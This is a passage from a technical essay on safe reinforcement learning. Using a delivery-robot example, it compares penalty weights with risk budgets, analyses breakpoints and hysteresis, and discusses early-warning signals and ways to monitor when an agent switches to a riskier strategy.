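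Measurement error also makes the breakpoint uncertain. Suppose the operator observes routes B and C for 1,000 shifts each, knows their rewards exactly, and counts incidents that occur independently. The 95 per cent range for the difference in incidents per shift is about 0.26 to 0.34, so the breakpoint could be between 4.4 and 5.9. With 10,000 shifts per route, the breakpoint's range narrows to about 4.8 to 5.2.

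A search over weights isn't enough for an agent that must keep to one strategy under a risk budget, because it misses strategies such as route D. The operator has to test budgets directly to find these strategies.

### How much margin is enough?

A margin has to cover both future changes to the weight and errors or changes in the strategies' rewards and safety costs. The best value for covering the first may not be the best for covering the second.

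| Penalty weight λ | Lead of route B | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.03 | C |
| 10 | 1.2 | D |
| 13.2 | 1.68 | A and D |
| 17.5 | 1.25 | A |
| 29 | 0.1 | A |

A weight of 17.5, midway between the breakpoints, leaves the most room for the weight to change in either direction. But B's lead is largest at a weight of 13.2, where any other route would have to gain at least 1.68 points to overtake it. Route D helps determine this value even though it is never the best route.

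An operator who is mainly worried about a switch to a more dangerous route can choose a higher weight. At λ = 20, C would have to gain 4.5 points to overtake B, and D would have to gain 2.7. The safe route A would have to gain only 1 point, but a switch to A would reduce deliveries rather than cause incidents.

The robot drives route B at every weight between 5 and 30, so keeping this margin doesn't change its behaviour. If an agent's behaviour varies continuously with λ, moving away from a jump also changes what the agent does. When there are thousands of breakpoints, the operator can't avoid them all and should concentrate on those where incidents change a lot.

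### A budget or a weight?

The main advantage of a risk budget is that it still limits incidents when the environment changes. Suppose λ = 10 and new customers raise the reward on route C from 10.5 to 12.1. The breakpoint between B and C moves from 5 to about 10.3, so a robot that replans switches to C and has four times as many incidents, although nobody has changed its settings. With a budget of 0.1, it would have stayed on B. If roadworks instead doubled B's incidents to 0.2, the robot with the penalty weight would keep driving B. The robot with the budget would divide its shifts equally between A and B, which would keep incidents at 0.1 but lower its reward to 7.5.

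*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that act on camera images and instructions, uses a cost budget because a fixed penalty makes the balance between reward and cost sensitive to a hand-chosen weight. SafeDojo instead adjusts the weight during training according to how far the cost exceeds the budget.

A policy that met the budget in training may exceed it after the roadworks begin, unless somebody measures incidents in operation and updates the agent. A single budget also adds up risk over all situations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it therefore can't guarantee safety in any particular state. A robot could stay within its overall budget and still be dangerous at one school gate. The remedy is a network that sets a different multiplier in each state, but this amplifies the oscillations already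 present in ordinary multiplier training.

A weight has the advantage of limiting how much reward the robot gives up to prevent an incident. At λ = 10, the robot never gives up more than 10 points per incident avoided. A budget below 0.1 makes it give up 30 points per incident avoided, by moving some of its shifts from route B to route A, and would make it give up 8,000 if the crawling route were the only safer alternative to B. Designers often combine the two by letting a budget adjust the weight up to a maximum. If the weight reaches that maximum, the robot may exceed the budget.

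*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests eight fixed weights and sets the maximum to the largest one up to which the agent keeps more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised reward. This maximum was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two, so a value that suits one task can be far too high or too low for another.

### Changing a threshold

Suppose an operator lowers λ from 10 to 4.9 in steps of 0.1 and checks the robot after each. If the robot stays on B at the tie, at λ = 5, the first 50 steps change nothing and the last one quadruples its incidents. Smaller steps would only add more checks that show no change before the jump.

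Limiting how many robots receive the new setting is more useful. Thirty trial shifts would produce an average of 3 incidents on route B or 12 on route C. Stopping the trial at seven or more incidents would detect a switch to C about 95 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time. The test works because incidents are fairly common. If they were a thousand times rarer on both routes, it would take 30,000 shifts.

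Before a change that might cross a breakpoint, the operator should test the strategies on both sides. Training a robot at λ = 5.1 gives plenty of evidence about route B but none about route C. Training at 4 and at 6 produces both strategies more reliably than training near 5, where small errors can decide which one appears. Under a budget, the robot rarely uses a new strategy at first, so ordinary testing reveals little about it. The tester should run a separate trial in which the robot uses only that strategy. This is easy with a list of routes but may be impossible with a neural network that has no way to select a strategy.

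A further problem is that reversing a change may not undo it, because of hysteresis. Weissmann and Shnerb (2015), in *Predicting catastrophic shifts*, give an ecological example in which the return point is far from the original threshold. If b is the amount of vegetation and α the stress from drought or grazing, then, leaving out the spread of plants between places,

db/dt = −αb + 40b² − 1.6b³.

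When α passes 250, the vegetation drops from 12.5 to zero. Reducing α to 240, or even to 10, doesn't bring it back, because a small amount of vegetation shrinks as long as α is above zero.

The operator of an artificial agent can often reinstall a saved copy of the old policy, an option an ecologist lacks. This reverses the change if its effects are stored in the agent's parameters, but not if they persist in the environment, as phosphorus does in the shallow lake, or if other agents have adapted in the meantime. In Vaid's experiments with coding agents, the history was in the conversation, and starting a fresh agent removed most of its effect. A rollback plan should therefore cover the agent's policy and stored memory, any other agents that learned from it, and the environment.

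### Agents that accept a new budget

Some agents can take a new cost budget as an input after training, so the operator can change it without retraining them. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such an agent from recorded runs. The network learns to predict the next recorded action from the recent states and actions and two targets, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. During operation, the program subtracts each reward and cost from its target as it occurs. To change the budget, the operator enters a different starting value for the cost target.

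An earlier version of this method only imitates the recordings, so it treats the cost target as a number to match rather than a limit. Bai and colleagues correct this during training by giving more weight to runs with high reward and low cost, favouring actions with a high estimated long-term reward, and applying a cost penalty whose weight adjusts automatically.

They tested the agent on 34 simulated robot and driving tasks, with three budgets for each. On average over the three budgets, its cost exceeded the budget in five tasks, compared with 11 for the earlier version. In the worst case, the average cost was about 2.5 times the budget.

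These averages could hide serious failures at individual budgets. Suppose an agent has a cost of 30 at budgets of 20, 40 and 80. It uses 150, 75 and 37.5 per cent of those budgets, an average of 87.5 per cent, so it passes even though it exceeds the strictest budget by half and doesn't respond to changes in the budget. The averages also can't show whether an agent's behaviour changes gradually or jumps between budgets.

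Bai and colleagues prove a bound on how closely an idealised version of the imitating agent follows its targets. For a run of H steps, the error is at most a constant times

ε(1/p + 2)H².

Here ε is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from a deterministic prediction, and p is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded run has exactly the requested reward and cost. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. A new budget is therefore least reliable when few recorded runs resemble the one the operator requests. The theorem limits only how far the cost can fall below its target, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above it. A similar argument may provide that limit.

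The agents in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also read their remaining budget, but they have to learn an unfamiliar task from their own recent history, with fixed network parameters. In a grid world with hidden obstacles, the share of episodes that exceeded the budget was 8.5 percentage points lower after training on examples with many different budgets than after training on a single budget. But in one of the navigation tasks, costs rose with training on many budgets.

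A second version, A-Lag, adds a correction during operation. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, and then rescales the probabilities. After each episode, it raises λ if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under. A-Lag had a lower average cost than the basic agent in all five environments but received less reward in four of them.

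| Simulated robot | Agent | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Basic | 35.6% | About 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | About 12 |
| HalfCheetah | Basic | 12.3% | About 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | About 13 |

An operator who tracked only the frequency of violations would prefer A-Lag for the first robot and the basic agent for the second. In each case the preferred agent has larger violations, so a monitor should record both frequency and size. A-Lag also isn't guaranteed to meet its budget. For a fixed history, raising λ can't increase the predicted cost of the next action, but that action may lead to a situation where later costs are higher.

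### Blending two safe strategies

An agent that uses one network for many budgets could combine strategies that are safe only separately. For continuous actions such as steering, both of these methods use a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Suppose half of the recorded cars steer 0.2 radians to the left of an obstacle and half steer 0.2 to the right. The best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and peaks at zero, straight towards the obstacle. A car that samples its steering from this distribution steers within 0.1 radians of straight ahead 38 per cent of the time, although none of the recorded cars did so.

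The network's other inputs reduce this risk. Once a car has started to move left, its recent history resembles only the recordings that passed on the left. If the two manoeuvres have different costs, the cost target can also distinguish them. The risk is therefore greatest when the car is choosing a side and when the budget falls between those of two recorded strategies. The correct response to such a budget may be to choose one of the strategies at random, but the network may produce an action halfway between them.

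A-Lag's correction may not help, because for continuous actions it predicts cost with a curve that can slope or form a valley but not a hill. An obstacle straight ahead requires a hill, with a high cost in the middle and lower costs on both sides. Neither work tests its agents for blending. A test would start the agent where two manoeuvres are possible, vary the budget in small steps, and inspect individual actions instead of average costs. A policy that chooses among several candidate actions, like that of Zou and colleagues, would remove the cause of the problem.

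### Warning signs before a fold

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes three signs that a system may be approaching a fold: it recovers more slowly from disturbances, its fluctuations become larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. All three come from critical slowing down. A locally best strategy sits at the bottom of a valley, and the steeper the valley's sides, the faster the system returns after a small push. At a fold the valley flattens, so the recovery rate falls to zero.

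To see how this affects the fluctuations, let yₙ be the distance from the bottom of the valley at measurement n and r the recovery rate. If a random shock of standard deviation σ arrives once per unit of time, then

yₙ₊₁ = ayₙ + shock, with a = e^(−r).

The correlation between successive measurements is a, and the variance is σ²/(1 − a²). As r falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance from 1.2σ² to 5.5σ². As r approaches zero, the correlation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

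An operator could measure r by nudging the system slightly and timing its return. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the nudges can be small enough not to trigger a switch, and recovery typically starts to slow long before the fold. If nudging is impractical, natural disturbances may be enough, and the operator can track the variance and correlation over time.

The method only works on something that can recover from a disturbance. An agent that keeps learning may return to its previous strategy, and the environment it manages may also recover. A deployed policy with fixed parameters doesn't change back after someone alters it, so there is no recovery to measure in its parameters.

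Evidence from other fields is mixed. Scheffer and colleagues report that correlation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes in one analysis. They also cite a rise in the variance of electrical brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) disputes that critical slowing down precedes seizures.

The signs can appear without a jump. Scheffer and colleagues note that slowing down also occurs before some steep but continuous changes, and that an unrelated trend in the disturbances can imitate it. The signs can also be absent before a real jump, for example if a rare shock pushes the system out of its valley or if conditions change too fast. In laboratory measurements of sound waves, *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found that the warning time shrank as the parameter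 changed faster. People usually change safety thresholds in a single edit. If an operator moves λ from 12 to 9 in one step, there is no gradual approach to a fold at 10 during which warning signs could be observed.

### Why the signs fail at a Maxwell point

At a Maxwell point, the current strategy is still at the bottom of a steep valley that hasn't changed much, but a separate valley has become equally deep. The robot with two speed ranges, from the discussion of singularity theory, has a Maxwell point at λ = 30 and loses its slow strategy at a fold at λ = 10. The table follows the slow strategy as λ falls, assuming that the robot's speed adjusts at a rate proportional to the slope of its score.

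| Penalty weight λ | Slow speed | Recovery rate | Lead over the fast strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.4 km/h | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 31 | 4.8 km/h | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 4.8 km/h | 6.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5.4 km/h | 4.0 | −3.4 |
| 12 | 6.3 km/h | 1.7 | −6.1 |
| 10.1 | 6.8 km/h | 0.35 | −6.7 |

If the robot improves its speed only in small steps, it stays slow until λ = 10, and the falling recovery rate gives plenty of warning. If it always finds the best speed overall, it switches at λ = 30. Just before that switch, at λ = 31, the recovery rate has fallen by less than a fifth, while the lead has fallen by 90 per cent.

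More data about the slow strategy wouldn't solve the problem, because measurements confined to small disturbances of the current strategy can't reveal how close the Maxwell point is. Suppose a new contract adds 1 point of reward at speeds around 15 kilometres per hour and changes nothing near 5. The Maxwell point moves from λ = 30 to about 33, but the valley near the slow speed keeps the same shape, so the recovery rate, variance and correlation don't change.

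Physicists make a similar distinction. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) notes that abrupt first-order transitions have no precursors in the standard theory. Precursors do appear at spinodal instabilities, where a state loses its local stability, as it does at a fold. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, argue that many natural switches happen away from any bifurcation, and they propose critical speeding up as a warning signal for some of these.

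For systems spread over an area, Weissmann and Shnerb suggest another signal, the size above which a patch of vegetation tends to grow, which they find by comparing maps from different dates. This critical size increases without limit as the system approaches the Maxwell point. In their vegetation model, that point is at a stress of about 222, well before the fold at 250. Disturbances create patches of bare soil, and beyond the Maxwell point the large ones spread. Both states are still locally stable there, so slowing down can't predict the change.

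A similar test might suit a large group of agents that copy their neighbours. The operator would record which sizes of cluster using the current strategy grow and which shrink. The test wouldn't work for a single agent or for robots that don't influence each other. The evidence so far comes from simulated vegetation.

### Measuring the lead over the runner-up

The lead of one strategy over another equals the difference in reward minus λ times the difference in safety cost. The operator can estimate this lead by running both strategies in a simulator or controlled trial and measuring reward and safety cost separately. Dividing the lead by the difference in safety cost gives the distance from the breakpoint. The operator can then rank the rival strategies by this distance and monitor most closely those that are both near the breakpoint and dangerous.

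This takes more data as the setting gets closer to a breakpoint. At λ = 10, route B leads route C by 1.5 points. If incidents are independent and the rewards are known, about 90 shifts on each route are enough to bring the standard error down to half the lead. At λ = 5.1 the lead is only 0.03, and the same relative precision takes about 58,000 shifts per route. An operator can therefore confirm a large lead with little data but can rarely prove a very small one. If the operator can't rule out a tie, it's safer to treat the setting as a breakpoint.

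Some training methods already produce part of the estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents with two critics, one network that predicts future reward and another that predicts future cost. The operator can combine their predictions for any λ, including an untried one, and compare the best action with the second best. But the critics usually predict what happens if the agent takes one different action and then returns to its usual policy. If an alternative strategy needs ten coordinated changes, each change may look bad by itself, and the comparison will overstate the current strategy's advantage.

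An agent trained with an entropy bonus may reveal the lead through its choices. If it picks between two routes with temperature τ, then

lead = τ × log(share of B ÷ share of C).

With τ = 0.1, a robot that drives C on 5 per cent of its shifts has a lead of about 0.29, which puts λ about one unit above the breakpoint. With τ = 0.01, the same lead would make C too rare to ever observe. The formula also assumes that training has produced the theoretically optimal probabilities.

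None of these methods can measure the lead over a strategy that nobody has discovered. Testing a known rival strategy may be too dangerous outside a simulator, and the simulator may be wrong about the risks that matter. For a language-model agent, developers could score examples of two strategies with the reward model from its training, but the scores would predict a switch only if the agent behaves as though it maximises them.

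Even a perfect measurement of the lead may not show when the agent will switch, because a learner that makes only small improvements can keep its strategy long after the lead turns negative. An operator who doesn't know how an agent searches should track both its lead and its recovery rate. The policy detectors that Pan and colleagues tested can add a check after a switch by comparing the new policy with a trusted one.

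### Jumps in the multiplier

For an agent under a risk budget, a sudden change in the Lagrange multiplier can be a sign of a new strategy before the agent uses it often. When the delivery robot's budget rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the correct multiplier falls from 30 to 5. At 0.11, the robot still drives route C on only one shift in 30, so the switch is easier to detect from the multiplier than from the robot's behaviour.

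But a jump can also be a false alarm. If a method solves for the multiplier exactly while holding the policy fixed, the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the measured cost exceeds the budget. Suppose a robot averages 0.24 incidents per shift and has a budget of 0.25. In a sample of 100 shifts, the measured average has a 37 per cent chance of exceeding the budget. The multiplier would go to its maximum even though neither the robot nor its environment had changed.

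With the smoother method of Yu and colleagues, a jump in the multiplier λ is better evidence that costs have changed. They prove that, between one policy and the next, λ changes by at most β times the change in a combined cost signal, which is the average cost plus a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised reward. With β = 0.1, for example, λ can rise by 1 only if the signal rises by at least 10. A large jump must therefore come from a large change in the measured costs, though a small sample can produce such a change by chance.

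A steady multiplier is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Once the multiplier λ reaches its maximum, the cost can keep rising while λ stays the same. If the update steps are small, λ can also look settled while the agent alternates between strategies. To separate these cases, the operator can freeze the policy and measure its cost again with new data. If this confirms that the cost has changed, the operator can then check whether reward and the mix of strategies changed too.

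### When the threshold itself fluctuates

A parameter that affects an agent's behaviour may vary from day to day, for example because a feedback rule keeps adjusting it. Perrier models such a parameter, α, as a random variable whose range includes a critical value. Damage is zero below that value, but above it the system moves to a new state x, and damage increases with x. In practice, operators should monitor the parameter and keep its distribution away from the critical value.

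Perrier claims that extreme damage is about as likely as a crossing. This assumes that x grows without limit just above the critical value, which isn't true of Perrier's own fold, where the critical value is zero and x is √(α/3). If damage is x², it exceeds 10 only when α exceeds 30. Extreme damage is then common only if extreme values of α are common, and it would be very rare if α were normally distributed.

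A simpler result doesn't need this assumption. If there is no damage below the critical value, the probability of any damage can't be greater than the probability of crossing it. Suppose the delivery robot's λ varies from day to day with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5. If its average is 6, λ falls below the breakpoint at 5 on 2.3 per cent of days, compared with about 0.003 per cent if its average is 7.

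These daily figures can be misleading if a single crossing can change the behaviour permanently. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one crossing in 100 days is 90 per cent with an average of 6 and 0.3 per cent with an average of 7. A robot that responds slowly may not react to a brief crossing, while one with hysteresis may keep the new strategy after λ has crossed back over the threshold. The operator therefore needs to know how long the parameter must stay past the threshold before the agent switches. Perrier's model doesn't include this delay because its system moves to the new state at once.
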